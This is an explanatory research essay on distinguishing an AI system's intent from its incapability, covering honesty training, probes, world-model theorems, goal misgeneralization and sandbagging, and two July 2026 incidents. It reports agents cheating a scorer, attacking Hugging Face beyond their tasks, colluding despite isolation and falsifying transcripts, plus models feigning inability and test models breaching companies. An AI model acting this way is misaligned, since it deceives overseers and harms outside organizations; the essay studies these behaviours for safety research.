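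The theorem also covers only agents that collect every available reward. If cold, bright days made up one training day in 10,000, an honest agent would earn 99.99% of the possible reward, and actual training might never make up the remaining 0.01%. Predictable mistakes still push training toward simulation, more strongly when the mistakes are more common.

### What reading internal states could change

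Both results assume that the reward depends only on what the developers can observe, which includes the agent's answers but not its beliefs. Methods that read the agent's internal states could relax this assumption, and Friedl and colleagues suggest feedback from such methods as future work.

Rewarding an agent when its answer matches its decoded belief would not by itself separate the honest agent from the simulator. In training, both know the weather and report it correctly, so a perfect probe would find that each one's answers match its beliefs. But developers could also use the probe to give feedback on days that the evaluator would misjudge. On a cold, bright day, the probe would read "sunny" while the simulator answered "overcast", and the developers could penalize the mismatch without knowing the weather themselves.

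This requires a probe that works on days for which nobody has correct labels. Developers would normally fit the probe to days that the evaluator has judged, and on those days the truth and the verdict are the same. The probe could therefore learn to read the agent's prediction of the verdict instead of its belief about the truth. The experiments with quirky models are mildly encouraging, but training had taught those models both the correct and the erroneous answers. Rewarding an agent for its probe readings could also teach it to change the states that the probe reads.

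Access to internal states could also help training distinguish between the two agents. Developers could edit the decoded belief about sunshine and check whether the answer changes, then do the same for the predicted verdict. An honest agent's answer should depend on the belief and not on the predicted verdict. Developers could then reject an agent whose answers follow the predicted verdict, even if its record in training is perfect. A negative result would be hard to interpret, as the failed edits in earlier experiments show.

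Some evidence suggests that changing models' internal states can make them more honest on questions with known answers. *Activation Steering for Aligned Open-ended Generation without Sacrificing Coherence* (2026) tested three ways of pushing Llama 3.3 70B's activations toward honesty. The model's honesty score on MASK rose from 53.6% to between 75.5% and 81.2%. The gains were largest for known facts and facts supplied in the prompt, and smaller for question types, such as statistics, that were less like those used to develop the method. Ren and colleagues had earlier trained Llama 2 models to shift their activations in a similar way. This raised the 13B model's honesty score by 13.1 points, compared with 8.8 for a simple instruction to be honest. For the 7B model, the instruction worked better, raising the score by 12.2 points compared with 6.6 for the training. None of these tests covers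 questions that the developers could not have answered themselves.

The proofs also assume that the agent makes no errors about what it observes. If the report gives a temperature of 10°C, the agent believes that the report gives 10°C. Language models do not always satisfy this assumption. For example, a few typos can change what a probe decodes from a sentence. A probe could help check the assumption by testing whether the agent has registered the measurement, but the proofs would still need the assumption.

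Reading an agent's internal states helps least with the assumption that the agent and its developers divide the world into the same variables. Developers fit a probe to one of their own concepts, such as "sunny". If the agent represents the sky with several quantities that match no human word, the probe may find a combination of them that agrees with "sunny" on ordinary days. On an unusual day, there may be no fact about whether the agent believes it is sunny, and so no honest answer for training to reward.

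## Which relation bears on intent and which on capability

When an AI system causes harm, its developers need to know whether it was unable to do better or was trying to do something else. Truth tracking seems to be evidence of capability, because a system can reach its goals in varied circumstances only if its beliefs about those circumstances are true. Belief–action fit seems to be evidence of intent, because a system's choices depend on what it believes and what it wants, so an observer who knows its beliefs can use its choices to infer what it wants.

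On this argument, a model that skips a patient's test lacks capability if it estimates the patient's risk at 0.05 when the true risk is 0.30. If it correctly estimates the risk at 0.30, it has some other purpose, though either conclusion can be wrong.

### Why success in changed conditions requires a causal model

*Robust agents learn causal world models* (Richens and Everitt, 2024) proves a version of the claim that capability requires true beliefs. The proof concerns an agent that makes one decision in an environment whose variables affect each other. The agent must still decide well after the environment changes, knowing what has changed but unable to practice in the new conditions. For example, the weather reporter that Friedl and colleagues describe might learn that a station's wind gauge has jammed at zero. A capable reporter would stop relying on the gauge and estimate the wind from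 the other measurements.

Richens and Everitt show that if an agent chooses optimally after every change of this kind, its choices determine all the causal links and probabilities that lead to its utility. The only exceptions are environments with very finely tuned probabilities.

The proof uses the agent's choices as measurements. Suppose an agent should test patients when their risk of a disease is above 10%, and an observer wants to infer the normal risk p from its choices. The observer describes wards in which an outbreak has infected a random share q of the patients, so that the risk is q + (1 − q)p. If the agent starts testing when q reaches 0.0625, p must be 0.04. The observer then describes wards in which everyone has to smoke. If the agent now starts testing when q reaches about 0.022, the risk when everyone smokes is 0.08, so smoking causes the disease. An agent can't switch at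 the right point in both cases unless its policy contains information about the effect of smoking.

If the agent is only nearly optimal, an observer can still recover an approximate model, though weak causal links may be missing.

Doctors are the paper's example of such agents. A doctor who moves to a ward where patients have received an unfamiliar treatment can't relearn the job by making random decisions and seeing what happens. To judge these patients' risks well, the doctor has to know how the treatment affects diseases and how those diseases cause symptoms. A medical AI system that adapted equally well would need similar knowledge.

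Richens and Everitt also prove the converse, that an accurate causal model is enough to find good policies for any goal that depends on the same variables. So the knowledge that would let an assistant cure patients would also let it harm them. This supports half of the simple argument, because an accurate model is then evidence of what a system could do but not of its goals.

### Success at many goals

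The theorem covers only decisions that don't affect the environment, which excludes most of what agents do. *General agents contain world models* (Richens, Abel and colleagues, 2025) removes this restriction and varies the goal instead of the environment. The agent acts step by step in an environment with a finite number of states, all of which it can observe. A goal is a sequence of up to n sub-goals, or a choice between such sequences. For example, a maintenance robot might have to either repair a machine in several steps or find an engineer.

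Suppose that for every such goal, the agent's chance of success is at least 1 − δ times the best possible chance. Let P be the probability that a certain action leads from one state to another. An observer can then estimate P from the agent's choices with an error of at most

√[2P(1 − P) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ))]

If P is 0.5 and δ is 0.2, the error is at most 0.11 for goals with 51 steps and 0.06 for goals with 201. An agent that can pursue long goals must therefore have learned a lot about its environment, even if it often fails. It can still be wrong about rare events, because the error can be large compared with a small P.

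An observer makes the estimate by giving the agent a choice between two incompatible goals and seeing which it pursues. For instance, the observer could ask a robot to choose between making a repair step succeed more than k times in n attempts and making it succeed at most k times. The value of k at which the robot switches goals indicates how often the step works.

Agents that care only about the next moment are an exception. Richens and colleagues constructed a policy that is optimal for all goals about the next moment whatever the probabilities are, so observing the policy reveals nothing about the probabilities. In an experiment with 20 states and 5 actions, agents that had mastered longer goals yielded more accurate models, even though every agent violated the theorem's assumption by failing completely at some goals. *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability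 and Stochasticity* (2026) extends the result to agents that see only part of their environment and to less general agents.

Richens and colleagues warn that their theorem doesn't show what an agent knows or whether it uses the model to plan. An observer computes the model from the agent's choices, just as a probe may compute an answer from activations. Richens and colleagues also describe a variant in which the agent acts nearly optimally according to its own model, which may be false. The same method recovers that model, but only by assuming that the agent's actions fit its beliefs.

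### What a false belief shows

These theorems let us infer true beliefs from capability. Inferring capability from true beliefs is less reliable, since a system might have an accurate model and plan badly with it. Richens and colleagues acknowledge that probing could find knowledge in such a system that their method would miss.

A false belief is stronger evidence of limited capability. If a system is wrong about something that a task depends on, it can't do that task reliably until the belief changes. But this does not show that the system was unable to learn the truth. Developers may have trained the false belief into it, as Slocum and colleagues did when they used training documents to teach a capable model that cakes bake at 450°F.

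A false belief can also serve a goal. Suppose a medical assistant gains from every scan it orders and never looks up whether the scans help patients. It can then sincerely believe that they help and recommend them, even if they don't. Its belief is false and each recommendation fits the belief, so measuring both relations at the time of a recommendation would suggest an honest mistake. The evidence of intent is its earlier choice not to check whether the scans help.

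Researchers could test for this by offering the information for free. A decision-maker that cares only about the patient can't expect to do worse with more information, since it can always ignore what it learns. If the assistant reads everything except studies that might count against scans, it probably wants something besides the patient's health. A single refusal would be weak evidence, because the assistant may not have realized the study was relevant.

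### Knowing and doing in a bandit task

An observer can make a similar mistake about a choice that goes against a belief, because the system may be unable to act on what it believes. Schmied, Bornschein and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs are Greedy Agents*, studied this with multi-armed bandits, a standard decision problem. The player has 50 presses to collect as much reward as possible from several buttons, each of which pays random rewards with its own unknown average. Pressing the button that has paid best so far earns a reward now, but another button might have a higher average.

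A well-known solution, the upper confidence bound algorithm, scores each button by its average reward so far plus a bonus for uncertainty. The bonus shrinks as the player presses the button more often. Suppose the red button has an average of 0.5 and a bonus of 0.3, and the blue button, which the player has pressed less often, has an average of 0.4 and a bonus of 0.7. The algorithm selects blue because its score is 1.1 and red's is 0.8. If there is a button the player has never pressed, the algorithm selects that one first.

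The researchers told Gemma 2 27B, an open Google model from 2024, to write out this algorithm, calculate the scores and act on them. They tested the model on 64 bandits. A rationale counted as correct if it gave the highest score to the right button. An action counted as optimal if the model pressed the button with the highest score, and as greedy if it pressed one that was only the best of those already tried.

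The model's rationales were correct 87% of the time. When the rationale was correct, the model chose the greedy action in 58% of cases (64% according to the paper's introduction) and the optimal one in 21%. By these definitions, the two actions differ only when the highest-scoring button is one the model has never pressed, so the model often worked out that it should try a new button and then pressed a familiar one.

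A result from the smallest model, with 2 billion parameters, suggests that this comes from a fault in how models choose, though it could in principle be a preference for familiar rewards. When one button appeared many times in the record of past presses, this model pressed it again up to 96% of the time, however small the reward. A preference for rewards would not explain that. Schmied and colleagues suggest that the habit comes from training on text, where copying a repeated pattern is often a good prediction. The 27B model mostly avoided this habit. It also performed nearly as well as the algorithm when the experimenters made it try every button at the start, so its main problem was failing to try new buttons.

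Schmied and colleagues then used reinforcement learning to train the 2B and 9B models on the rewards that followed from their own written reasoning. Both lost less compared with always pressing the best button. The 2B model also changed in more specific ways:

- The share of buttons it tried rose by 12% after 30,000 training updates.
- The share of choices that copied the most frequent action fell from 70% to 35% when the record contained few repetitions, but stayed high when it contained many.
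- With a bonus for trying new buttons during training, the share of buttons tried reached 70%, compared with 50% without it.
- In tic-tac-toe, its average result against a random opponent rose from 0.15 to 0.75, and against a strong search program from −0.95 to 0, which is a draw.

These improvements don't show whether the original fault was in skill or preference, since rewarding a model can change both. Imitation worked even better, and a 2B model trained on the algorithm's choices performed about as well as the algorithm. The researchers did not train the 27B model, so it is unclear how far training would close the gap measured in it. All these models are far behind the leading ones of 2026.

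Poor fit between a model's beliefs and its choices is therefore not, by itself, a sign of bad intent. Good fit makes it possible to attribute an intention, because an agent intends an outcome only if it acts on a belief that the action will bring it about. If a model presses whatever button it saw most often, no belief about rewards explains the press. But if it presses the blue button when it expects a reward for it and stops when it no longer expects one, an observer can say what it was trying to do, whether harmful or not. Training a model to act on its beliefs makes it better at pursuing its goals, including any bad ones, but also makes those goals easier to identify.

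Evidence of intent becomes strong when the same goal keeps predicting what the system does as its beliefs and circumstances change. One choice that fits a belief is not enough, because any single choice would fit some preference.

### Goal misgeneralization

A system can also be competent, act on its beliefs and still fail at its task. In goal misgeneralization, a system stays competent in new circumstances but pursues a goal other than the one its developers trained it for. *Goal Misgeneralization* (Shah, Varma and colleagues, 2022) describes an agent that had to visit colored spheres in the right order. During training, an expert partner visited them in that order, and the agent learned to follow the partner.

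When the researchers turned the agent's view upside down, it got stuck and did nothing coherent, which is a capability failure. When they replaced the expert with a partner that went in the wrong order, the agent avoided obstacles as skillfully as before but followed its partner from one penalty to the next, and did worse than an agent that stood still.

Shah and colleagues count a system as capable of a task if a little tuning, such as a better prompt or a small amount of extra training, would make it do the task well. In goal misgeneralization, the system is capable of the intended task, but its behavior is consistent with some other goal. In a capability failure, the system couldn't do the intended task even after such tuning. *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2021), an early study, explains that goal misgeneralization can happen when a feature of the environment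 coincides with reward in training but not afterward.

More accurate beliefs can make this kind of failure worse. *The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective* (2022) considers a system that plans using one model of what its actions will lead to and another of what is rewarding. Improving its predictions should reduce capability failures. But if its model of reward is wrong, better predictions help it pursue the wrong goal more competently.

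It can be hard to tell a wrong goal from a false belief. In another of Shah and colleagues' experiments, an agent collected apples for reward and shields for protection against monsters. It trained in episodes of 25 steps, with monsters almost always around. In tests with 200 steps, it often destroyed all the monsters but kept collecting shields instead of apples. It may have come to value shields for their own sake, or it may have valued only apples and believed that more monsters would come. Shah and colleagues' definition covers both cases, because it concerns behavior and doesn't require the agent to have an internal goal.

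The behavior of Gopher, an early language model with 280 billion parameters, was ambiguous in the same way. The researchers gave it ten worked examples in which the computer asked a user for the values of two unknowns before doing a sum. When asked to evaluate 6 + 2, Gopher replied "What's 6?" It may have had the goal of asking questions, or it may have believed that the task required a question.

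In principle, a probe could separate these explanations by decoding whether the agent with the shields expects another attack. If the agent doesn't expect one and still collects shields, a false belief about monsters isn't the reason. Training on episodes of 100 steps fixed the problem, but this doesn't show which explanation is right, because longer episodes would correct either a false belief or a wrong goal.

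### Feigned inability

A system may also fail a test on purpose, which researchers call sandbagging. A model might believe that developers will restrict or retrain it if it does well on a dangerous task, and so give answers it knows are wrong. Its belief–action gap is large when judged by the task's scoring, but may be zero when judged by the model's preference for avoiding restrictions. The failure looks like a lack of capability, but it requires true beliefs about the task and a choice that fits them.

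Deliberate failure can look just like the bandit result, in which a model works out the right action and takes another. One difference is that genuine inability should not depend on what the model expects to follow from a good score. To test this, researchers could train two copies of a model on opposite sets of documents, as Højmark and colleagues did to study reward-seeking. High scores would lead to restrictions in one set and to wider use in the other. If only the copy that expects restrictions fails, the failure is probably deliberate. If both fail equally, the model may be unable to do the task, or it may have another reason to hide its ability.

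Shah and colleagues' definition of capability suggests a second check. If a small amount of training produces a large improvement, the model already had most of the ability. This doesn't prove the model was pretending to lack it, because the bandit models also improved with training. A misplaced cut-off, like the one Villuri and colleagues found, can also hide an ability without any intent to hide it.

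Scores below chance are stronger evidence that a model is hiding what it knows. A model that guesses on 100 questions with four options should get about 25 right, and it has less than one chance in a thousand of getting 10 or fewer. A score that low therefore suggests that the model has some information about which answers are right. But a cut-off consistently applied in the wrong direction can also produce such a score, and a model could hide its knowledge by answering at random, which would put its score near chance.

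### Systematic and random errors

If a system pursues a wrong goal, it should make the same kind of error repeatedly, while a system that can't carry out its plans may fail in a different way each time. Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026), in *The Hot Mess of AI*, used this idea to ask which kind of failure to expect from more capable models. They ran each model on the same question many times, usually at least 30, and split its error into two parts:

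error = bias² + variance

Bias is how far the model's average answer is from the right one, and variance is how much its individual answers differ from their average. The paper defines error-incoherence as the share of the error that comes from variance.

Suppose the right answer to a yes-or-no question is "yes", with "yes" counted as 1 and "no" as 0. A model that always answers "no" has a squared bias of 1 and no variance, so its incoherence is 0. A model that answers "no" half the time has an average answer of 0.5, so its squared bias and variance are both 0.25 and its incoherence is 0.5. A model that answers "no" only 10% of the time has a squared bias of 0.01 and a variance of 0.09, so its incoherence is 0.9. A high score therefore means that a model's errors are inconsistent, not that the model is erratic overall.

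Hägele and colleagues tested Claude Sonnet 4, o3-mini, o4-mini and the Qwen3 models on science questions, programming tasks and questions about AI safety. Errors were more incoherent on questions that took more reasoning or more actions. The difficulty of those questions could explain this, so they also compared longer and shorter attempts at the same question. The longer attempts were about as accurate but much more incoherent.

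Larger Qwen3 models were less incoherent on easy questions and somewhat more incoherent on the hardest ones, though that trend was noisy. In a separate experiment, the researchers trained small networks to imitate a program that moves step by step toward the lowest point of a mathematical function. As these networks got larger, their bias fell much faster than their variance, which suggests that they learned the right target sooner than they learned to follow a long path to it.

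The paper concludes that failures of advanced AI may look more like industrial accidents than like steady pursuit of a wrong goal. The choice of tasks limits the evidence for this. To measure bias, the researchers needed tasks with clear right answers, and they believe the training objectives for these tasks were not seriously wrong. They expect bias to dominate as models improve if developers reward the wrong thing.

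Bias and variance also do not correspond neatly to intent and inability. A model that believes cakes bake at 450°F will make the same mistake every time, even if its goal is right. A model that pretends to be incapable may choose wrong answers at random, deliberately adding variance. A model whose estimate of a risk changes between conversations will make inconsistent decisions, even if each fits its estimate at the time. To interpret either kind of error, researchers have to find out whether it came from the model's belief or its choice.

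### A diagnostic table

The table lists what an observer might find after decoding a belief, watching the choice and asking for a report. "Poor" means poor by the standard of the task.

| Decoded belief | Choice | Report | Readings left open | Measurement that would separate them |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accurate | Poor | Matches the belief | Inability to act on the belief; a misplaced cut-off; different costs | Change the stated costs, then separately add worked examples or move the cut-off |
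| Accurate | Poor | Denies the belief | Feigned inability; information that the network contains but doesn't use | Change what the model expects a good score to lead to; edit the belief |
| Accurate | Competent, but serves another goal | Matches the belief | A wrong goal; a false belief about what the task requires | Guarantee the suspected goal by other means; decode what the model thinks the task is |
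| False | Fits the belief | Matches the belief | Inability to learn the truth; a belief trained in; avoidance of the truth | Offer the missing fact for free, and see whether the model takes it and changes its choice |
| False | Right for the task | Matches the belief | Luck; different costs; a probe and a report that both miss the belief in use | Repeat with many cases and varied costs; edit the decoded belief |
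| Not available | Fits the report | False | A sincere mistake; consistent misreporting | Decode the belief |
| Changes between runs | Changes between runs | Changes between runs | Unstable beliefs; random choices | Measure belief and choice in the same run |

The first five rows are hard to tell apart when researchers cannot decode beliefs. Researchers can still change the drawbacks of an option, its expected consequences or the available facts, and see how the choice changes. Varying one of these at a time makes the results easier to interpret.

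### Test agents that reached real organizations

Two incidents that came to light in July 2026 show why the distinction matters. In both, AI agents taking cybersecurity tests got into the systems of real organizations, but the agents in one case seem to have understood their situation very differently from those in the other.

*Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), by the AI evaluation organization METR with a researcher from Redwood Research, describes a case in which OpenAI was testing agents on ExploitGym, a set of hacking tasks. OpenAI had meant to isolate the agents from each other, but roughly 1,200 of them communicated, and about 700 of these joined an attack on Hugging Face, a machine learning platform. Some of the tasks were impossible because of flaws in the benchmark, and agents given those tasks were looking for ways to cheat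 the automated scorer.

The agents believed they could find clues about the scorer on Hugging Face. They recognized that attacking the site was outside their assigned tasks. METR concludes that they seem to have attacked it mainly to learn how the scorer worked, not to steal answers.

A false belief was part of the reason for the attack. The agents already had a way to produce the answers the scorer required, but they thought the scorer would also check how they had obtained those answers and disqualify them. As far as METR understands, OpenAI had not implemented any such check, so the agents could have cheated successfully without attacking anyone. Correcting this belief might have prevented the attack, but the agents would probably still have cheated.

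In this case, the false belief was not a sign of low capability, and the agents' choices fit the belief well enough to conclude that they intended to learn about the scorer to get a passing score. This account fits some behavior less well, because some agents risked failing their own tasks by running experiments to produce information for the group. METR reports that these agents sometimes believed they had already seen something that would disqualify them, in which case they had little to lose by risking failure.

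The attribution rests mainly on more than 70,000 messages and files that the agents exchanged, and on about 1,300 transcripts that include their written reasoning. This evidence consists of reports and actions, not decoded beliefs. The agents researched how to falsify their own transcripts, and METR found small falsifications in roughly 7% of the transcripts it evaluated. Still, messages that openly share ways to cheat are hard to explain as an attempt to look innocent.

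The investigators had more material than people could read, so they gave much of the analysis to AI agents, which they describe as often unreliable. OpenAI could also remove non-public information from the published account, though METR states that, except where noted, OpenAI removed nothing important to the conclusions.

Researchers could test the motive more directly by giving new agents the same impossible tasks in a sealed copy of the environment and telling some of them exactly how the scorer works. If the stated motive is right, the agents who know how it works should have no reason to attack.

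The other case involved three Anthropic models, Claude Opus 4.7, Claude Mythos 5 and an internal research model. According to bne IntelliNews' *Anthropic says Claude AI models breached three companies during cyber tests* (2026), Anthropic disclosed on July 30 that a configuration error had given the models access to the open internet during tests. PBS reports that the models had to find a piece of secret information on another machine as part of a fictional scenario. Mexico Business News' *Anthropic Reveals Claude Breached Three Companies* reports that the models believed the real systems they reached were part of the simulated exercise.

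If that is right, the models had a false belief about their targets, and their choices fit both that belief and their assigned task. Their motive was to complete the exercise, and nothing in this account suggests that they wanted to harm a real company. Anthropic found the incidents when it reviewed its records of 141,006 test runs. It says the models had received their usual safety training, although the tests ran without the monitoring and filters it uses for released models.

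The false belief explains what the models did, but it does not show what they would have done if they had known the truth. To find out, researchers could repeat the exercise in a closed environment and plant clear evidence that one of the machines belongs to an outside company. If a model stops, it was probably mistaken about its target. If it notices the evidence and continues, correcting its belief is not enough to stop it. The OpenAI agents attacked their target even though they had recognized that it was out of bounds.

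Neither account establishes how the models came to behave this way. The Decoder reports that METR wants future investigations to examine whether particular reinforcement learning runs reinforced the misbehavior, whether agents actively deceived people, and whether they would have gone further in other circumstances. METR expects a full investigation could take weeks or months.
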